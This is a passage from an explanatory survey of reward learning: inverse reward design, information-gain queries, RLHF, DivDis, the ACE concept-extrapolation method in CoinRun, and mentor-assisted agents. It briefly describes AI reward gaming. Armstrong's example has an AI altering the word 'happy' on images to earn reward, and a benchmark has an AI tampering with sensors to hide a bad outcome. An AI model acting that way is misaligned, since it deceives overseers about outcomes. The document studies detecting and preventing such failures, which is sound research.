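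The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. The researchers had it draw several reward functions from its belief and judge each step by the lowest reward any of them gave it, because planning with the average reward would ignore the uncertainty. On test maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot avoided the lava. It also avoided lava in a harder version, where it saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square and the designer had fitted a reward to samples of the three familiar terrains. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier of those terrains, which could mistake lava for the target.

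This caution also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Applied to CoinRun, the method would, surprisingly, make the agent doubt a correct reward function. A reward for reaching the wall would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the agent would still consider the coin and the wall about equally likely to be the goal. But training alone doesn't let it distinguish this case from the lava case, and its doubt gives it a reason to ask.

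### Choosing between reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) turns the design process into a series of such questions. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function considers only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. When she adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she stops revising it. She has forgotten overnight flights, and inverse reward design can't infer her preference about them because it learns only that the $7 flight was best.

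In the active version, Alice chooses between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads to buying the $6 overnight flight and the other to buying an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the daytime one, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the extra $2. She can answer by comparing the flights, without judging the numbers in the reward functions.

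A series of small choices can reveal more than one large choice. If Alice always answers correctly, choosing the best of 100 reward functions reveals only which one is best, while comparing them in pairs can eventually reveal how she ranks all 100. In simulations, large choices gave better results after one question, but small choices did better after about five questions. A person could also adjust the weight of a single feature, such as the penalty for overnight flights, while the learner holds the others fixed.

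Mindermann and colleagues used only simulated people in these tests. Their method also can't learn the value of a feature that is absent from the environment used for its queries, so it wouldn't help with lava, and it couldn't determine whether the coin or the wall was the goal from the original CoinRun levels alone.

### Information gain

A learner that can ask only a few questions needs a good way to choose them. One popular rule, volume removal, picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most candidate objectives. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule can choose questions people struggle to answer. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal splits the range in half by asking whether the person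 prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that asking the person to compare two identical movements gets the best possible score under this rule, although the answer would reveal nothing.

They recommend choosing questions by information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the reward function:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

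H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty also used to choose which inputs to label. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward function, which arises when the person finds the choice hard. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

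The table applies the formula to four comparisons in CoinRun, starting each time from even odds between coin and wall.

| First clip | Second clip | Chance of choosing the first if the goal is the coin | Same, if the goal is the wall | Belief in "coin" after that choice | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes misplaced coin | Reaches wall without coin | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
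| Takes misplaced coin | Falls into lava before the wall | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Takes coin beside wall | Falls into lava before the wall | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Takes misplaced coin | Takes the same coin in the same way | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A learner that considers only its uncertainty about the answer would rate the first and last comparisons equally, since it assigns 50% probability to each possible answer in both. Subtracting the person's own uncertainty distinguishes the two comparisons.

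Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The learner should stop when even the best question would provide too little information to justify the person's time or other resources it uses. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports user studies in which each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. The robots learned faster from the questions chosen by information gain.

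The same principle applies when the learner asks for demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses where an expert's demonstration should start. An earlier rule favoured starting points from which the expert's actions were hard to predict. One of the paper's grid worlds has a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert acts at random, and the earlier rule requests demonstrations from jail forever. Choosing starting points by information gain avoids this, because no reward function would make those actions more predictable.

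### Asking only what affects behaviour

An informative question can still be useless if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. A cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn lie on a grid with walls, and the robot can take only four steps. Two routes could be best, and both pick up the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot only needs to ask how much the person likes apples and corn. A method that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

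Information Directed Reward Learning generalizes this in two steps:

1. The learner draws several reward functions from its current belief and finds a good policy for each. From these it picks the two policies whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
2. It asks the question that promises the most information about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated clips of the robots' behaviour. They measured regret, which is how far the learned policy's return fell below that of a policy trained on the true reward. After 20 questions, a swimming robot's regret was 2.4, compared with 11.8 when the learner asked about random clips and 13.3 when it chose questions to maximize information gain about the reward function. The other methods asked about parts of the corridor that made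 no difference to the best policy.

The method took about 40 hours of computing per run, compared with 2 to 3 for the simpler methods, mostly because the learner kept retraining its candidate policies. When it trained them only once, regret rose to 7.6, still lower than with the alternatives. In further tests, which used neural networks as reward models and comparisons as questions, the method did better on average but worse than random questions in a few environments.

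The method's focus on one environment is a serious limitation for unfamiliar inputs, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. If someone moves the walls, the robot may be able to reach the pear but not have learned whether to pick it up. In CoinRun, the learner would have no reason to request feedback about the coin and the wall unless it also considered levels with misplaced coins.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, offer a more flexible approach. Many reward functions with different parameters lead to the same behaviour, and there is no point in asking which of them is correct. The designer therefore supplies a measure f of how similar two reward functions are in their effects, such as whether they rank a given set of behaviours in the same way. The learner asks the question that maximizes

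E[f(r, r′)]

where r and r′ are two reward functions drawn from its belief after the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. Once the remaining candidates are all equivalent under f, further questions are pointless.

The behaviours used to compute f can come from a different setting than the questions. A designer could ask people about movements in a simulator but compute f on movements of the physical robot. In experiments that included simulated assistive robotics and a language task, this approach beat ordinary information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that carried over to new settings. In CoinRun, if the designer computed f only on training levels, "coin" and "right wall" would count as equivalent and the learner would never ask about them, but if the designer included levels with misplaced coins, the difference would become the most important thing to ask about. The designer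 thus needs some idea of how future situations might differ from training, but doesn't need to know the right behaviour in each.

### Reward models and RLHF

A full Bayesian update is practical when there are only a few candidate objectives, or when each candidate is a weighted sum of a few features. It is much harder when the reward function is a neural network with millions of parameters. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would score behaviour. They adjusted the network to make people's comparisons as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

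Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised a game or a simulated robot task and learned to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. The system picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and people chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. New comparisons kept arriving as the agent's behaviour changed, which helped stop the agent from exploiting errors in the reward model.

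The researchers chose the clips by training several reward models and selecting the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This is the ensemble disagreement score from active learning, applied to comparisons instead of labels. It is only a rough substitute for information gain, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same approach to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the standard pipeline:

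1. Starting from a pretrained model, here GPT-3, the developers train it to imitate responses that people have written to sample prompts.
2. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. A reward model r(x, y), which gives a score to response y to prompt x, trains on these comparisons. Its loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with one response in place of each clip.
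3. The language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model produced in the first step.

Demonstrations come first and comparisons refine the result, as in the robot experiments. The answers are noisy here too, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues, the people who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

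The reward model lets a limited number of comparisons guide training on any number of prompts, but it doesn't keep a list of candidate objectives. If two objectives explain all the comparisons equally well, the network's biases determine how it scores unfamiliar responses, just as a classifier's biases determine how it labels a blue square.

Some later methods don't use a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes several. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself. The implied reward for a response depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than it was before this training. DPO saves a step, but the objective inferred from people's answers is harder to inspect or reuse because it exists only in the language model.

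Recent work tries to restore the uncertainty that a single reward model leaves out. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, update an approximate belief over a neural reward model's parameters after each comparison, so the learner can sample plausible reward models and look for questions that distinguish them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also combines Bayesian inference with RLHF and tests it on language models, although a program simulated the human feedback. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a simpler uncertainty score to choose pairs of responses one after another, on the grounds that some pairs are far more informative than others.

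## How few answers can decide between rival objectives?

The Bayesian methods described so far start from candidate objectives that someone has supplied. Other methods build a short list of candidates from data and then ask people which one is right. If the right candidate is on the list, a single answer can be enough to identify it.

### Counting answers

A series of k yes-or-no answers can come out in only 2ᵏ ways, and each candidate objective needs an outcome of its own. A learner that starts with N candidates therefore needs at least log₂ N answers, rounded up, to be sure of ending with one, however well it chooses its questions. Two candidates need one answer, eight need three and a million need 20. An assistant that doesn't know whether someone minds layovers, overnight flights or tight connections has eight candidates, and can find the right one with three questions by asking about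 each dislike in turn.

The learner can reach this minimum only if each question splits the remaining candidates evenly. If every question can rule out only one candidate, the learner needs up to seven answers to decide among eight candidates.

The answers also have to be correct. If a person errs one time in ten, all three answers are right only 73% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 92% but takes nine answers, and asking five times raises it to 97% but takes 15. A learner that tracks probabilities can do better by repeating only the questions that are still in doubt. But an answer with a 10% chance of error carries only 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the learner still needs roughly twice as many answers as it would from someone who never errs. Repetition helps only if the errors are independent, and a person who has misunderstood the question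 will probably give the same wrong answer again.

### Training a classifier's heads to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, build a list of candidate rules for classifiers with a method called DivDis. In their main example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could fit them by using either the animal or the background, and the label of one photograph of a cow in the desert would decide between the two rules. Ordinary training finds only one rule, usually the one that is easier to learn. Training several networks separately doesn't help much, since they all tend to learn the same easy features.

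DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads, on top of a shared body. All the heads learn to label the training data correctly. They also make predictions on unlabelled inputs from the new situation, and the training algorithm pushes those predictions towards statistical independence. It minimizes

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ D(fᵢ)

L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between the predictions of two different heads on the unlabelled data, or how much one prediction reveals about the other:

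I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares how often each pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. The last term, D(fᵢ), compares the share of inputs that a head puts in each class with the share the designers expect. It keeps a head from giving every new input the same label. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

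Suppose the learner trained on red squares and blue circles also has an unlabelled pool in which all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common. If both heads sort by colour, each prediction determines the other, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one head sorts by colour and the other by shape, their mutual information is zero, so training favours that pair.

Rewarding the heads only for disagreeing could fail, because one head could give the opposite of the colour rule on every new input while still relying on colour. Penalizing mutual information also discourages that pair, which shares 1 bit. The rule "A for anything red or square" shares 0.31 bits with the colour rule, so DivDis with two heads would tend not to find it, which is a drawback only if the person had that rule in mind.

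Once the heads are trained, DivDis scores each unlabelled input by how much their predictions differ, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|. It requests labels for the highest-scoring inputs and keeps the head that predicts the most of these labels correctly. The score resembles the ensemble disagreement score from active learning, but DivDis trains its heads to differ and uses the labels to choose between finished classifiers. A handful of labels can therefore determine how the system treats every later input.

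A person can sometimes choose a head without labelling anything. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Heat maps of a single training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so someone who knows the task could choose the right head from those maps alone.

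### Four labels against 128

In their version of Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues removed every training picture of a bird against the wrong background, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, while DivDis, which used 16 labels to choose between two heads, scored 82.4%.

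With only four labels, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128, on this dataset and on a similar one of celebrity faces. One added the newly labelled pictures to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. The comparison slightly favours DivDis, because it also learned from unlabelled pictures that the other methods didn't use. Even so, the first stage matters. When the researchers used labels to choose between two separately trained networks, the worst-case accuracy was only 36.0%.

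Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for labels on randomly chosen inputs. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best two heads. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples is likely to stray from the true value. With m labels, the chance of misjudging a given head's error rate by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). Adding this up over N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

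For two heads with a gap of 0.5 and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, the bound gives 36 labels. For twenty heads it gives only 54, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of heads. But if the gap between two heads shrinks to 0.1, the bound rises to 877. Telling apart candidates that behave almost alike takes many random labels, though confusing them also does less harm on typical inputs.

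The bound is pessimistic for an easy case. If one head is always right and the other is wrong on half the inputs, five random labels have a 97% chance of including an input that distinguishes them, and one such input is enough to identify the better head. On the images of digits and photographs, DivDis found the better head with one label when it chose the input, and with 32 labels when the inputs were selected at random.

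The gain was smaller on a naturally occurring medical problem. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead of the disease. In patients without drains, DivDis ranked an X-ray showing the disease above one without it 73.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for ordinary training. The researchers had balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed drains, which requires already suspecting that drains are the problem.

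### One bit of feedback in CoinRun

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, calls this kind of problem concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that used to accompany it no longer occur together. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he gives the example of an AI that earns reward for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. If it gains the ability to change the text, it can produce pictures of unsmiling people labelled "happy". At that point it should generate both the face and the word as candidates for what its reward depends on.

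*CoinRun* applies an algorithm for this, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), to the game in which trained agents run past a misplaced coin. The procedure had five steps:

1. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which showed it which situations earned reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward information there.
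3. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.
4. The system could then show a person two images, each typical of what one candidate scored highly, and ask which showed success. The answer is one bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with misplaced coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

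The researchers compared ACE with three other agents on 50,000 new levels. The baseline agent switched at random between rightward moves, and the "prudent" agent used both of ACE's candidates without asking which was right.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Margin over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent, no answer | 65.42% | 9.92 |
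| ACE, one answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

ACE beat the baseline by more than four times as much as the standard agent did, though the ratio is so large partly because the standard agent barely beat the baseline. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, so it is hard to tell how many of these misses came from a poorly inferred goal and how many from a lack of skill.

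Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practised on the new kind of level. This practice amounted to only 0.05% of the original training, but a useful comparison would have been a standard agent given the same practice with "reach the right-hand end" as its reward. Still, the agents' behaviour suggests a real change of goal. In one level where the standard agent jumped endlessly against the far wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

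### What is public about ACE

The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and describes its inputs and outputs, but not how the algorithm constructs the two reward functions. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that a patent was pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with about half as many new levels.

Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a version for image and text classifiers with two classes, 0 and 1. Like DivDis, it trains several heads on labelled data and on unlabelled inputs from the new situation. With two heads, the algorithm looks for the k unlabelled inputs that the heads are most likely to label 0 and 1 respectively, and minimizes the average over those inputs of

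−log p₁(0 | x) − log p₂(1 | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two heads give. It does the same in the other direction, with 1 for the first head and 0 for the second. Both heads thus become more confident where they already disagree most, and small accidental differences can grow into distinct rules. On all other inputs, they remain free to agree.

The designer sets k by choosing a minimum for the mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the candidates disagree. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a minimum of 0.1, the algorithm would normally train the heads to disagree on 50 inputs in each direction.

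On the standard version of Waterbirds, ACE (with a minimum of 0.5) identified birds with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for DivDis. The difference was larger for the second head, which identified the background correctly 90.7% of the time in ACE and 72.9% in DivDis, so ACE separated the two rules more cleanly.

Other researchers can now test the classifier version. The CoinRun result is harder to check, and no one seems to have published an independent reproduction of it. Shah and colleagues did reproduce the original failure, and found that ordinary training prevented it if the coin appeared at random places in the rightmost fifth of each training level. Unlike ACE, that remedy requires the true reward in varied levels.

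### Pursuing both candidates

The prudent agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. It needed no answer from a person, and its margin was nearly three times the standard agent's. CoinRun suits this approach because the agent can often earn both rewards. Where taking the coin ends the level, as in the version Langosco and colleagues used, the agent has to reach the wall first and then come back for the coin.

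Averaging candidate objectives works less well when they compete for the same resources. Suppose an agent has ten hours, and one candidate gives a reward of 1.1 per hour of work while the other gives 1 per hour of different work. The average is highest if the agent spends all ten hours on the first. If the agent instead maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards, log R₁ + log R₂, it spends five hours on each, because the logarithm gives diminishing returns and falls without limit as either reward approaches zero. Armstrong offers this kind of conservative mixture as a placeholder for others to build on.

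Compromising between candidate objectives doesn't work when they are opposed. As Armstrong told AXRP, a goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with a goal of human flourishing, since a world can have plenty of both. But no compromise will satisfy both an objective that values human happiness and one that values extreme suffering.

Designers can sometimes choose between candidates without labeling any examples, if they know how the candidates relate. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on detecting measurement tampering, where an AI system may interfere with sensors to hide a bad outcome. The two candidates are "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome". In this benchmark, the system never tampers when the outcome is good, so the candidates disagree only when the outcome is bad but the sensors report a good one. The right candidate is therefore the one that answers "no"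 whenever they disagree. On a task about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialized method.

### The cost of unlabelled examples

ACE's single answer in CoinRun came after the agent had explored 50 levels with misplaced coins. DivDis also needs unlabelled inputs from the new situation. These inputs must include some that distinguish between the rival objectives, as the pool must in ordinary active learning.

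Accuracy also depends on how often the rival rules agree on the unlabelled inputs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that pushes its models to disagree on every unlabelled input. Using the images of digits and photographs, they varied how often the two rules agreed. DivDis worked best when the rules agreed on half the unlabelled images, and D-BAT when they never agreed. At other proportions, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points. Someone deploying a classifier seldom knows this proportion in advance, because measuring it requires knowing what the rival rules are.

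ACE assumes only a minimum for the mix rate, which is a weaker assumption but can also be wrong. Daniels and colleagues found that a minimum of 0.5 performed poorly when the true rate was lower, while a minimum of 0.1 lost accuracy as the true rate rose. They suggest trying a range of values and choosing the highest that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This worked reasonably well, but they chose the cut-off knowing the true mix rate and the test results.

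Unlabelled examples are usually cheaper than labelled ones, but a system may have to act before it has enough of them. Kahn attributes the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018 to training data that showed people only at crosswalks. A car can't collect 50 examples of pedestrians crossing elsewhere before checking whether its category of "pedestrian" is too narrow. Armstrong told Kahn that the company hoped to reduce the number of examples needed to zero, so that a system would find the right objective the first time it encountered something new.

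### When the right candidate is missing

Armstrong thinks getting the right objective onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing it, and calls asking a human a "practical stopgap" for current systems. If an AI is hesitating between making people happy and making videos of happy people, most of the work is done, because the right objective is already a candidate. Benoit and colleagues make the same point about DivDis. If none of the heads has learned the right rule, no number of labels for choosing between them will produce it.

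Lee and colleagues built collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. In training, each picture predicted the label perfectly. With four heads, the best head for the digits was 99.4% accurate, but the best head for the photographs was only 53.4% accurate. Guessing gives 50%, and the upper limit for the photographs was 68.7%. A person who wanted the collages sorted by photograph could have said so and still not got a useful classifier.

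Doubling the number of heads requires only one more answer under ideal conditions, but it doesn't reliably add the right rule. Four heads did better than two on the collages, but Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from more than two in their own experiments. The choice of network mattered more. On two standard image datasets, switching from the best architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. They were also able to design unlabelled data so that one type of network learned the right rule while another did no better than guessing, and then reverse the result with different data. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can also learn to differ on something irrelevant while still fitting the labelled examples.

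Newer methods can produce alternatives with less computation. *DIVERSE* (2026) adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and, without retraining it, searches for settings that preserve its accuracy but change its predictions. This makes it practical to list more alternatives, but equally accurate networks can differ in many ways that no person would recognize as a difference in goals.

A learner that asks as few questions as possible also can't tell when its list of candidates is incomplete. If the person has "red or square" in mind and the list holds only colour and shape, the learner finds the mistake only by asking a second question, about a red circle. Likewise, with eight candidates and three well-chosen questions, every possible set of answers points to one of the eight, even if none is right. The extra answers that guard against human error can also help detect an incomplete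 list, provided they concern different inputs. If even the best candidate repeatedly fails to match them, the learner has reason to doubt the list.

### Lists that are too rich to split

Fixing this by starting with a very large list can destroy the saving. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them all. If every one is a candidate, log₂ N is 1,000, and the learner saves nothing over asking for every label. The saving comes from ruling out nearly all of these possibilities before asking anything.

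Even a moderately long list of candidate rules can take many labels to narrow down. Suppose the list contains a rule h and, for each of the 1,000 inputs, another rule that differs from h only on that input. If h is correct, each label eliminates only one rival, so eliminating them all takes 1,000 labels. Ten answers would be enough if each one could halve the list of 1,001 candidates. Very general sets of hypotheses, such as the set of all computer programs, contain many groups of rules like this.

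Choosing the wrong one of these rivals causes an error on only one input. That error may matter little when the inputs are photographs of birds, but it could matter a lot if the input is an important decision. It is sensible to give simple rules a higher prior probability, so that h starts out much more probable than versions of itself with an arbitrary exception. Relying on simplicity alone is risky, though, because in CoinRun "go right" is arguably simpler than "get the coin".

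Armstrong's own reply is that unlabelled data shows which distinctions are worth considering. Suppose each image shows one handwritten digit above another, both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If new unlabelled images include zeros above ones and ones above zeros, but the strokes within each digit still appear together, the learner needs separate candidates only for rules based on whole digits. Lee and colleagues use the same idea when they treat rules that agree on every unlabelled input as equivalent. The learner can also ask about something broader than a single label, as ACE does when it shows what would count as success under each candidate reward function.

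Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised a case that new data doesn't resolve so easily. Suppose an AI has learned that Filan wants a high bank balance. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps getting longer, so the AI is always in a situation it has never seen before. Under one candidate objective, Filan wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low balance after that. This candidate fits all the evidence gathered before the blockchain reaches that length. Filan asked why averaging it with the objective on which he always wants a high balance wouldn't leave the AI indifferent to the balance.

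Armstrong answered that for every candidate that reverses a preference for no reason, another doubles it, and the two tend to cancel out. When Filan pressed the point, Armstrong compared it to the problem of induction, the question of why past regularities should continue, which is answered with a prior. He would base the prior partly on simplicity, partly on the fact that other human values don't suddenly reverse, and partly on what people say when asked whether they would want theirs to. If the reversed candidate has a probability of 1% and the ordinary one 99%, their weighted average keeps 98% of the original preference, while at even odds it keeps none.

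## When does asking about unfamiliar inputs fail?

A learner that decides when to ask can fail to ask about an input that matters, or it can ask about inputs when it can't use the answers. Lowering the threshold for asking makes it miss fewer inputs but waste more questions. The clearest examples come from CoinRun, for missed inputs, and from systems that answer questions about pictures, for wasted questions.

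### CoinRun with a mentor

A mentor is a person or expert system that a deployed agent can ask what to do. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a mentor could help an agent that had learned the wrong goal. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with misplaced coins. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor's action replaced its own for one time step.

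The agent's policy gives every possible action a raw score, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities and draws an action at random from them. The researchers tested five rules for when the agent should ask for help: when the highest probability was low, when the highest logit was low, when the probability of the drawn action was low, when the logit of the drawn action was low, or when the entropy of the probabilities was high. They set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of the values from training. The harm of a mistake relative to the burden of a request varies between applications, so they set no penalty for asking and compared the rules at equal rates of asking.

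All five rules beat playing without help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But all five did worse than asking at random with a fixed probability at every step.

The agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became uncertain only when the level didn't end as usual. Random requests also came at the beginning and in the middle of a level, when the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

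A threshold that would have made the agent ask on 20% of training steps made it ask on about 20% of steps in the new levels too. So overall, the agent was about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in levels it had mastered.

The researchers next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw image of the game and did barely better than the uncertainty rules, perhaps because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The other version used activations from the second-to-last layer of the agent's policy network. It did clearly better, but only about as well as asking at random. It made requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between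 those requests and the appearance of the coin, so it probably helped for the same reason that random asking did.

### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two asking policies directly on levels with misplaced coins. At every step, each policy chose between the agent's action and the mentor's. This method is impractical because it needs the new levels in advance. Both policies did far better than every other method, and also beat the mentor playing alone.

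The two policies differed only in their inputs. The one given the raw image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to request help near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the misplaced coins were on ledges, so letting the mentor handle the ledges led to many coins being collected without the policy needing to recognize one.

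Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. The network could earn full reward in training without representing it, and the reward estimates in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues didn't depend on the coin either. This evidence is still indirect, because a policy that has learned a good strategy involving ledges may not use other information in its input. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to detect the coin from the agent's features, much as Tamkin and colleagues did with birds and backgrounds.

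Image classifiers have a similar problem. Many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs rely on a trained classifier's features or confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that training doesn't push a classifier to learn anything beyond what separates its own classes. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far their features lay from those of the training pictures. A randomly chosen dog scored as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them overlapping features. Confidence scores can't make up for this, because the network computes them from the same features.

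Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the problem a better detector could fix. Using features from four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they trained a simple linear classifier to separate familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. The classifier had labelled examples of the unfamiliar photographs, which a real detector wouldn't have, but it still couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. A standard distance score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the most relevant features. But the features that helped most with one kind of unfamiliar photograph made detection of other kinds worse, so designers would need to know in advance what kind to expect. Larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers did not remove the problem.

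A detector that works from the raw image still has the information about the coin, but nothing in its input indicates that the coin matters. Every CoinRun level is new in many ways, and only the coin's position changes what the agent should do. The asking policy that took the raw image as input learned to respond to the coin because it earned reward on the new levels. ACE found the coin without that reward, but it also needed images from the new levels.

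### Asking when a level takes too long

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a follow-up to the CoinRun experiment. Pavel Czempin led the follow-up, which was still under submission at the time. In it, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its highest action probability is low, and under the other, it asks with the same small probability q at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including an ensemble and Deep SVDD, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand over to the mentor.

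Asking with a fixed probability per step has much the same effect as asking when a level takes too long. The probability that the agent has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

If q is 1%, a level that lasts 30 steps has a 26% chance of producing a request, and one that lasts 300 steps has a 95% chance. An agent that has missed the coin keeps playing at the wall, so requests are concentrated in the levels where it needs help.

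This is the same rule as the random baseline in the earlier experiment, so it has now ranked at or near the top twice. The rule based on the highest probability did worse than random in 2024 but did well in the follow-up. A likely reason is that the mentor now keeps control for longer, so when the agent asks at the wall, the mentor can go all the way back for the coin instead of taking a single step.

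That works only because passing the coin does no lasting harm in CoinRun. Plaut acknowledges this and suggests testing a version of the game in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. If reaching the wall killed the agent, asking at the wall would be useless, and waiting for signs of delay before asking would often be too late.

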